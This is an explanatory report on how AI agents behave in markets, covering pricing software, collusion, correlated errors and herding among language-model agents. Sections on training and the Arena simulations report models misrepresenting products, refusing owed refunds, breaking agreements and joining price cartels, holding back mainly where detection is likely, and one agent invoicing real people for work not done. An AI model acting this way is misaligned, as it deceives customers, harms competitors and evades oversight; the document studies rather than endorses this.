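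The multitask model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 helps explain both results. A worker divides limited attention between several tasks, and the employer can measure performance on only some of them. The more the employer pays for what it can measure, the more attention the worker takes away from everything else. An instruction to maximise profit has much the same effect on an AI agent, even though the agent receives no wage.

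Suppose an agent has six hours of computing a day to divide between bargaining with suppliers and handling complaints. It chooses s hours for suppliers and k hours for complaints to maximise

a × S(s) + b × K(k) − cost of the hours used

S is the money it saves on supplies, and K is what customers gain from proper answers. The weights a and b depend on the agent's goal. If the goal is profit alone, and customers who get no refund come back anyway, then a is 1 and b is 0. Each further hour on a task is worth less than the one before:

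| Hour spent on the task | Gain from suppliers | Gain from complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $6 | $10 |
| 2nd | $5 | $4 |
| 3rd | $4 | $0 |
| 4th | $3 | $0 |
| 5th | $2 | $0 |
| 6th | $1 | $0 |

If the owner's and customers' gains count equally and computing is free, the best plan is to spend four hours on suppliers and two on complaints. The owner then gains $18 and customers gain $14. An agent told to maximise profit spends all six hours on suppliers instead, even if it has no ill will towards customers. The owner gains $21 and customers gain nothing, so the owner's extra $3 costs customers $14.

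Now suppose each hour of computing costs $1.50. The agent drops the sixth hour on suppliers, because it saves only $1. It won't use that hour on complaints either, because this would cost $1.50 and earn nothing. When computing was free, an agent trained to be helpful could have used spare time on complaints without lowering its score. With the fee, doing so would lower its score, which fits what Soltes and Jung saw in the logs.

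Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task should often weaken the rewards for the measurable ones, or even pay a fixed wage, so that the worker doesn't neglect the rest of the job. The example also depends on customers not reacting. If people who are refused a refund stop coming, some of the $14 becomes the owner's loss, and an agent with a long enough horizon should account for it. This matters more for a neighbourhood café, which depends on regulars, than for a vending machine on a busy street.

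Owners may also find a vague goal convenient. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, who cheated more when they could delegate a task to an AI than when they did it themselves. They were especially likely to cheat when they could set a broad goal without asking for anything dishonest.

### Training a model to win customers

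The Arena agents had finished training before they opened a shop. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained on success with customers. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon, and twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the winning pitches; in the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tried the models on 1,024 other products and had GPT-4o look for claims that misrepresented the products.

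| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

For example, one trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case whose description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

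El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is small enough that it could be chance. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose by more, but sales hardly changed.

El and Zou's other tests strengthen the evidence. The researchers also trained the models to win votes and to attract attention on social media, and various kinds of harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. Made-up facts in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, an increase too large to attribute to chance, but they became less common in Llama's posts. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout, but these did not fully offset the effect of rewarding success.

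In a real market, selection could have a similar effect even if nobody trained a model this way. If owners keep switching to whichever agent sells most, and exaggeration increases sales, the more deceptive agents will spread. How far they spread depends on whether customers discover the deception. The simulated customers chose a pitch but never received the product, so they could not, for example, return a watch case advertised as silicone if it turned out to be another material.

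### Perhaps the agents are only playing

The main objection to the Arena evidence is that the agents may treat it as a game. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar in ordinary life, and a model harms no one by refusing refunds to customers it knows are simulated. The transcripts give this objection some support. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message.

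In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among the company's recent models, according to its release notes. Days later, Andon Labs published the results with 11 broken agreements. The two companies may have measured different things, or the model may behave differently when a prompt tells it to do whatever it takes to win.

According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but that no one has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business. The more harmful mistake would be to take a real shop for a simulation, because the agent would then refuse refunds to real customers as if no one were harmed. A shop run entirely through emails and payment tools looks much the same to an agent as a simulated one.

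The comparison with poker also has a weakness. Poker players agree that bluffing is allowed, whereas nothing in the Arena's instructions told the agents that lying was part of the game. Many people would probably pay the refunds even if they knew that only the final balance counted. GPT-5.5 paid them under the same prompt, so the set-up does not force an agent to cheat.

The other models also had limits. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules", and the simulation includes a tool for reporting unfair behavior. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than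 short-term gains. If newer agents hold back mainly to avoid being caught, they may behave better than they did in the Arena when real customers and competitors are watching, but no better in a market where nobody checks.

There is much less evidence of how agents behave outside simulations, but what exists is not reassuring. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, an agent running a real business sent real people invoices for work it had not done.

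## Has pricing software raised prices in real local markets?

Pricing software has probably raised prices in some local markets. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations and American apartment buildings. The increases appear mainly where competing sellers all use pricing software or use the same program. In the apartment market, the software also lowered rents during a recession. This evidence all concerns tools older than language models.

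### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol margins in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have to disclose their prices, so the researchers could track prices closely. However, no public record shows which stations bought the software.

They inferred this from changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations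 qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its business is already changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. A brand's head office may help pay for the software for reasons that have little to do with any one station's local business.

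Adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local rival saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% rise in its margin adds about 3 cents, or just over 2%, to the price.

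Where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast matching makes undercutting less profitable, as in tacit collusion. The method may account for some of this result, because a faster reaction to rivals was one of the four signs used to identify adoption, though that would not explain why the stations reacted faster only to cuts.

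The estimates also depend on the method. An earlier draft by Assad and the same colleagues put the increase at 9% on average and 28% where both of two rivals adopted the software. If a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, the estimate would include the effects of both changes. The researchers also could not see which vendor each station used. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems, so rivals may often have had the same program.

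### American rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which pricing software American apartment landlords used. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, and software recommended the rents for about a third of those apartments.

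Until the end of 2017, RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor's Lease Rent Option (LRO) dominated the market for rent-setting software. RealPage then bought LRO. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of the recommended rents.

Landlords who used pricing software responded faster to changes in demand. During the recession, from 2008 to 2010, they charged less than similar buildings nearby and filled more apartments. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and left more apartments empty. Landlords without the software seem to have been slow both to cut rents and to raise them. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the markups of landlords without the software were 49% too high to maximize their own profit in 2009–2011 and 29% too low in 2016–2019.

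In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same pricing product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster responses do not fully explain this, because if the software only helped landlords read demand, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. The share of buildings using the other product made no significant difference.

Higher costs in some neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also tested directly whether landlords priced as rivals or as a group, using data from ten cities:

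1. They estimated how renters respond to rents. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose about 1.3%.
2. From this they calculated the markup each building would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the higher markup it would charge if it maximised the joint profit of everyone using the same software.
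3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent to get the building's implied costs.
4. They checked which set of costs looked more plausible. The number of similar buildings nearby, for example, should affect a building's markup but not unexplained changes in its costs.

For 2009–2017, a model in which users of the same product, YieldStar or LRO, set prices jointly fit the data significantly better than one in which they set prices individually. The test showed no significant sign that YieldStar users coordinated with LRO users.

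Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019, up from about $14 in 2009. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, but $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion. The true effect could be larger, because the estimate leaves out rent increases that landlords without the software made in response.

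The merger offers some evidence against coordination. If users of the same product price jointly, combining the two groups of customers should have raised rents most where each product had a large share. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect in the year after the merger. They think this is because RealPage kept the two systems separate, as the company has also said. But they acknowledge that the result would also fit a market with no coordination.

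The results also depend on how accurately the researchers measured renters' responses. In a 2024 version, the losses from a 1% rise were 4.8% for one building and 1.9% for all of them. *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, used those older figures, so its estimate does not independently confirm the result.

Coordination might raise prices more in other trades than in apartment rental. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in a PYMNTS article that it has little effect on rents because apartment buildings are nearly full. A full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so the two hardly compete and have little to gain by coordinating. Cafés with empty tables have more to gain because each can serve the other's customers.

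### How a faster rival can raise every price

Prices can also rise when only one seller has fast software. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest one.

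The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones' price changes. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual.

Brown and MacKay use a simple model to show how this can raise every price. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost nothing to supply. Each sells 100 units when both charge the same price. For each cent a shop charges above its rival's price, it sells one unit fewer and the rival sells one more.

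If both shops set prices once a week, at the same moment, the competitive price is $1. Now suppose the second shop can change its price at any time:

1. The slow shop posts its price for the week.
2. The fast shop sees it and charges whatever earns it the most. If the slow shop charges $1.50, this is $1.25.
3. The slow shop sells 75 units and earns $112.50, more than the $100 it would earn if both charged $1.
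4. If the fast shop stayed at $1.25, the slow shop could earn $126 by cutting its price to $1.20. But the fast shop would immediately drop to $1.10, and the slow shop would earn only $108.
5. The slow shop therefore keeps its price at $1.50.

| Second shop's speed | Slow shop's price | Second shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | $1.00 | $1.00 | $100 | $100 |
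| Twice as fast | $1.20 | $1.10 | $108 | $121 |
| Immediate | $1.50 | $1.25 | $112.50 | $156.25 |

This is not tacit collusion, because the fast shop always charges the price that is most profitable at that moment, even when that means undercutting. It can therefore be completely myopic. The slow shop only has to foresee the fast shop's reaction within the week. Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs of patient and myopic models may have priced high for a similar reason.

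The slow shop has little reason to catch up, because if both shops were equally fast and set each price freely, the price would return to $1. In the middle case in the table, the slow shop earns $8 more than it would if both were fast.

Prices can rise further if both shops use automatic rules tied to each other's prices. Suppose each charges $1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge $1.50, the monopoly price in this model, and each earns $150. If one shop cut its price to $1.20, its rival's rule would set a price of $1.40, and the shop that made the cut would earn only $144. Neither rule uses past prices or starts a price war.

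Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing speed and automatic reactions raised average prices by 5%, using a version of the model fitted to the five retailers. They had to simulate this effect rather than measure it because none of the retailers changed speed during the study. The price gaps could also have other causes, such as slower retailers having customers who care less about price, though Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs explained little.

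In a later theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show that a fast seller that commits to a pricing rule for several periods can push prices up even when its rival considers only short-term profit. Customers can end up worse off than under full collusion. A focus on short-term profit may therefore fail to protect customers if just one seller has faster software and a fixed rule.

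### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

Some Amazon sellers use software that undercuts rivals but periodically resets its own price higher. Musolff studied these sellers in 2022 and found pricing patterns that, in Lee's summary, are consistent with tacit collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim note that such tools usually follow a fixed rule based on a rival's price and do not learn.

Suppose two sellers offer the same item and take turns undercutting each other by 50 cents, with one cut every hour. Neither will go below $10, so the price falls to $10 and stays there. Now suppose one seller resets its price to $20 at midnight. It sells nothing for an hour, because its rival is still at $10. The rival's software then raises its price to $19.50, and the undercutting starts again. The price takes most of the day to fall back to $10, and the lowest price on offer averages about $14 over the 24 hours.

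The seller that resets its price upwards loses little by giving up an hour of sales at midnight, when few people are shopping. If a rival's rule is to always undercut by 50 cents, the rival's price will rise too, even though its owner has not agreed to anything and may believe the rule keeps prices low.

### Telling the causes apart

Prices could rise after sellers adopt pricing software because the sellers tacitly collude, because a shared vendor uses rivals' data to set prices jointly, or because sellers can estimate demand better. Each cause should produce somewhat different patterns in the data.

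| What happens | Better reading of demand | Tacit collusion | Shared vendor sets joint prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller with no rivals adopts | Margin can rise | No effect | No effect |
| Demand falls | Users cut prices sooner than others | Users keep prices higher | Users keep prices higher |
| More rivals adopt the same product | Prices and sales move together | Prices rise, sales fall | Prices rise, sales fall |
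| Rivals use different vendors | Same benefit | High prices still possible | No joint pricing |

The German study is fairly good evidence that the software did not raise margins mainly by gauging demand better, because that should have helped stations without rivals too. A simple speed advantage over rivals does not fit either, since margins did not rise when only some stations adopted the software. But the study lacks data on which software each station used, so it cannot separate tacit collusion from the effects of a shared vendor. Automatic rules tied to rivals' prices could also explain the higher margins.

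Calder-Wang and Kim's study does the most to separate the causes. The rent cuts during the recession show that the software helped landlords gauge demand, and the ten-city test suggests that landlords also priced jointly. Because the coordination appears only among users of the same product, a shared vendor seems a more likely explanation than separate programs learning to collude with each other. But the study cannot show how users of one product came to price jointly. The vendor might have designed the software to do this, or the programs might have learned it. The programs might also have underestimated how many tenants a landlord would lose by raising its rent alone, because their records came from periods when many landlords raised rents together.

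Sharing data can also change prices without any coordination. Suppose two cafés near a stadium both get busy. Neither owner knows whether this is luck or a large crowd, but a vendor that sees both cafés' sales does. If the vendor tells them about the crowd, each may raise its prices for its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating this effect from collusion in American rents. The method finds which costs could explain the observed rents if each landlord maximised only its current profit, whatever information it had. If all of those costs are implausible, the rents probably depend on the threat of later punishment.

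### When governments restrict pricing tools

Several American cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence, have banned rent-pricing algorithms, according to the University of Florida's *Data debate*. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before these bans, so they cannot show what happened to rents afterwards. Their results suggest that a ban in a strong market could lower rents by removing both the joint markup and the faster increases. In a recession, a ban could keep some rents higher for longer, because landlords would be slower to cut them. Anyone comparing average rents before and after a ban could therefore mistake a change in demand for an effect of the ban.

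Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Before that, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of sharp increases and gradual cuts. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after it at about 15,000 stations. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, but margins on diesel showed no clear change.

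Jung and colleagues suggest that the rule may have made tacit collusion easier by making prices more predictable. The rule also makes undercutting riskier, because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day. But the study covers only four weeks, when a war in Iran was disrupting oil prices, and it has no comparison group because the rule applied to every station at once. Nor can it isolate the effect of software, since the rule also covers stations that don't use it. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that slower repricing means lower prices.

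### Field data on language models

There is much less evidence on how language models affect prices in real markets. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that businesses had started using them for pricing too recently to produce public data at scale. They mention Delta Air Lines' announcement that it is using generative AI to set some domestic fares, but this does not show whether fares rose. The accounts of Andon Labs' shops do not describe how nearby competitors responded to the shops' prices.

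The older evidence may apply best where many small shops rent their agents from the same supplier, much as landlords used RealPage's pricing software, or where one shop can reprice much faster than its neighbours. It may apply less well to shops with few customers, because a small café gives its software far fewer sales to learn from than a petrol station or a large landlord does. German petrol stations also have to disclose their prices, while a café's agent may have to find out what the café across the street charges and may not notice a price cut for days.

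## What happens when many agents react alike to the same signal?

Shops can make the same mistake at the same time without watching each other, and their errors then add up instead of cancelling out. A town may run short of bread one week and throw bread away the next. Language models act more alike than people do, and simulated markets made up of them have shown crowding, overstocking and price swings. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly this affects real AI-run shops.

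### Copying, sharing a model and reading the same forecast

Suppose every café in a town stocks up on iced coffee for the same weekend, and then it rains. The cafés may have copied one another, run on the same model, or relied on the same forecast. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding the cafés' orders from one another would prevent only the copying, and giving them different models would not help much if they all relied on the same forecast.

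Copying can be sensible for each shop and still mislead all of them. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of "informational cascades". Suppose shops decide one after another whether to stock a new drink, which is as likely to fail as to succeed. Each shop has done a small survey that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier shops chose but not their survey results.

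1. The first shop follows its own survey.
2. The second shop also follows its own survey. If that survey disagrees with the first shop's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the shop trusts its own.
3. If the first two shops both stock the drink, the third should stock it too, even if its own survey says no, because two surveys outweigh one.
4. The fourth shop learns nothing from the third one's choice, so it is in the same position and also copies. So does every shop after it.

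The chance that the shops end up copying the wrong choice is 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. If 100 shops pooled their surveys and followed the majority, they would almost never be wrong. In a cascade, the hundredth shop sees many matching decisions that may be based on only two surveys.

In an Anthropic test that comes fairly close to this situation, groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and facts that only one of them knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other Claude models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These agents could explain their reasons to each other, so shops that see only each other's orders would probably find it even harder to notice that the majority is wrong.

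Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can make the overall result worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two employers that can each hire a quarter of the applicants. Half the applicants are good workers. Each employer uses an AI agent to screen them by reading either their CVs or their letters, which are equally informative. If the two agents read different documents, 73% of the people hired are good workers. If both read the same one, the figure is 69%, because an applicant who looks misleadingly good in that document impresses both employers. Two shops that use the same model to pick suppliers could lose out in the same way.

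Reacting to the same signal helps a market when the signal is accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset with language-model traders and traders that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information about the asset's value, the price followed that value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up only of language models, the average gap between price and true value became five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so part of this effect may come from the models following instructions rather than from the false information itself.

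### Why a hundred sellers can behave like three

If shops make unrelated mistakes, a large number of them protects customers, because one shop's surplus offsets another's shortage. Statisticians measure how much a quantity varies by its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. For n shops whose individual errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between any two of them,

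variance of the average error = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that two shops' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. If the errors of 100 shops are uncorrelated, the average error has 1% of the variance of one shop's error. If every pair of shops has a correlation of 0.3, the average error has (1 + 99 × 0.3) ÷ 100, or about 31%, of that variance, which is about the same as averaging three unrelated shops.

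| Correlation | 10 shops | 100 shops | 1,000 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.77 | 79% | 77% | 77% |

The table gives the variance of the average error as a percentage of one shop's variance. As the number of shops grows, this percentage falls towards the correlation but never below it.

Suppose 100 bakeries each need 100 loaves a day and typically order 20 too many or too few. If their errors are unrelated, the town's total order is typically off by about 200 loaves out of 10,000, or 2%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the total is typically off by about 1,100 loaves, or 11%. Each bakery is as accurate as before, so an owner who checks only their own shop's record would see no difference.

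Ross and colleagues also split the similarity between agents into a part that comes from their models and a part that comes from information they all share. The rest of each agent's behaviour is its own. Suppose the model accounts for 20% of the variance in the bakeries' errors, a shared forecast for 10%, and each bakery's own circumstances for 70%. The errors of two bakeries then have a correlation of 0.3 if they use the same model and 0.1 if they don't. If the 100 bakeries divide evenly among four models, the variance of their average error is about 16% of one bakery's, roughly half what it would be with a single model. Even if every bakery had a different model, about 11% would remain, mostly because of the forecast.

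### How alike language models are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models.

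Kim and colleagues also simulated employers hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 employers' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. But if a new baker asked local shops to stock her bread, they could likewise all turn her down for the same mistaken reason.

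Forecasts matter more directly to a shop, which has to guess how much it will sell. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With errors that similar, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error variance by only about 15% compared with using one model. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research. Surprising events also push forecasters' errors in the same direction even when they reason differently, so 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models think.

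Ballestero and colleagues asked both 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a color or a flower. Some just had to answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant, and some earned one for giving a different answer.

| How often two participants gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
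| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models understood the task, since their written reasoning in the last condition was mostly about finding obscure answers. But copies of the same model tended to find the same one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise found that identical copies do well in games that require them to match and badly in games that require them to differ.

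This similarity extends to longer tasks. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents each had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. If half the businesses in a market started out selling the same goods, they would serve their customers badly.

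More capable models may be more alike. Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations and removed the part of each answer that responded to mispricing. The rest was more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. This result comes from only seven models and could easily change, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for accuracy.

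### Stocking up after a good week

Sellers who react alike can also make prices swing from week to week, even if nothing outside the market changes. In the cobweb model, which Mordecai Ezekiel described in 1938, sellers base how much they stock on the last price. After a high price, they all stock more, and the surplus pushes the price down. They then all stock less, and the shortage pushes it up again.

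Suppose a town has 100 flower shops, and each normally stocks 10 bunches a week and sells them for $5 each. Flowers wilt, so the shops sell whatever they have that week. Each shop stocks 1.2 more bunches for every dollar last week's price was above $5, and 1.2 fewer for every dollar it was below. Every 100 extra bunches in the town lower the price by $1.

If a wedding pushes the price up to $6 one week, the shops together stock 120 extra bunches the next week, and the price falls to $3.80, which is $1.20 below normal. Each week's gap from the normal price is −1.2 times the previous week's, so the swings grow. If half the shops hold their stock steady, only 60 extra bunches arrive, each gap is −0.6 times the previous one, and the swings fade.

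| Week | Price if every shop follows last week's price | Price if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 2 | $3.80 | $4.40 |
| 3 | $6.44 | $5.36 |
| 4 | $3.27 | $4.78 |
| 5 | $7.07 | $5.13 |
| 6 | $2.51 | $4.92 |
| 7 | $7.99 | $5.05 |

The shops don't have to differ much to prevent this. The swings fade, though slowly, as long as 17 of the 100 shops hold steady.

Stocking the same amount every week is also more profitable. If a bunch costs a shop $3, a shop that follows last week's price earns about $38 over weeks 2 and 3, because it has the most flowers when they sell for the least. A single shop that stocks 10 bunches every week earns about $42. An agent that learns from its records should therefore stop following the last price, but it needs several weeks of records to learn this, and an agent with a short horizon may not look back that far.

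Groups of early language models mostly reached a stable price in a market like this, but more slowly than people. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put six agents in a market where a higher average price forecast leads to more supply and so to a lower price. If all six had expected the last price to continue, the price would have alternated above and below the stable price, with each gap 95% as large as the one before. About half of the first gap would have remained after 15 periods. People reached the stable price within about ten periods, GPT-4 agents in 10–15 and GPT-3.5 agents in about 25. GPT-4 and people must therefore have used more than the last price in their forecasts.

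The price settled when each GPT-4 agent received the reasoning behind three or more of its past forecasts, but not when it received only the reasoning behind its latest one, even though it could still see every past price. The models' forecasting methods also varied less than people's. Newer models may well do better, but an owner who shortens an agent's memory to save on computing could cause prices to swing again.

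### When the crowd always loses

Some decisions go wrong because everyone makes them. A forecast of how crowded a place will be, for example, can't be right if everyone acts on it. The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard example in 1994, named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version in which an agent earns 10 for going to the bar if fewer than 70% of the agents go, loses 2 if the bar is fuller than that, and earns 1 for staying at home. Food trucks that choose between two squares have a similar problem. If they all conclude that the north square will be quiet because it was busy yesterday, they will all drive to the south square.

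In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents competed for two places. Groups of larger models exceeded the limit of two in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Both did much worse than agents tossing coins, who would have exceeded it in 31.25% of rounds. The comparison between larger and smaller models is unreliable because other settings also differed between the runs, and most of the models are now old.

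Mori and Johnson attribute overcrowding to similar reasoning that makes agents move together, but some of their results suggest a simpler cause. Three agents told to be optimistic competed for one place and exceeded the limit in 89% of rounds, yet their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three agents choosing independently would exceed it just as often if each tried for the place about 79% of the time. These agents shared a constant tendency to try too often, which the variance formula misses because it covers only errors that vary. Similarly, if every bakery in a town bakes 10% too much every day, the town has 10% too much bread however many bakeries there are.

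Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the El Farol problem into the minority game, in which all players choose one of two sides at the same time and those on the less popular side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the game to test how much a better model helps once competitors have it too. Eleven agents played, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the cheaper Flash-Lite. Each gained a point for winning and lost one for losing.

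| Agents on the better model | Their average score per round minus the others' |
|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | +0.11 |
| 2 of 11 | −0.02 |
| 3 of 11 | −0.04 |
| 6 of 11 | −0.33 |

In Chong and colleagues' explanation, weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, and stronger agents profit by choosing the other. The weaker agents chose their favored side about 54% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than the other side. The stronger model was more predictable, choosing its own favored side about 74% of the time, a difference of 47 points. If the stronger agents always lean against the weaker ones, the two pulls balance when the stronger model's share f satisfies

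(1 − f) × 0.078 = f × 0.474

which gives a share of about 14%. Beyond that, the stronger agents become the crowd. In the experiment, their advantage disappeared at about 13%.

When all eleven agents used the better model, each lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all used the cheaper one. Eleven agents choosing by coin toss would have lost about 0.25 each. But Chong and colleagues ran each combination only one to three times, and the single stronger agent's advantage was smaller than its margin of error. It is also unclear whether the better model was predicting the other agents' choices, since six agents with any shared habit will usually be in the majority of eleven.

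Competition for limited capacity can also escalate when agents aren't choosing between two sides. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system that could run only a few at once. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them, or about one in 20,000. The agents' similarity is only part of the reason, because asking more often improves an agent's own chances, so agents with quite different models might also have flooded the queue. Shops' agents could overwhelm a small supplier in the same way if they all tried to get the same delivery slots.

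Agents sometimes manage to limit crowding. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), twenty agents could talk to one another, and attendance stayed only slightly above the bar's limit, according to Mori and Johnson's summary. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when they shared network capacity over several rounds, and also when they played as firms choosing how much to produce. Firms that cooperate in such a market usually produce less, so the same tendency that relieves congestion could also raise prices.

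### Orders that grow along a supply chain

A small change in what customers buy can become a large change in what suppliers have to produce. Suppose a shop sells 10 cartons of milk a day and keeps four days' worth in stock. When sales rise to 12, the shop orders 12 to replace what it sold and 8 more to bring its stock up from 40 to 48, so its daily order doubles from 10 to 20. If its wholesaler follows the same rule, it orders 20 to replace what it sold and 40 more to bring its own stock up from 40 to 80. The dairy's orders have then risen from 10 cartons to 60 after a 20% rise in sales, and they will fall sharply once the stocks are full.

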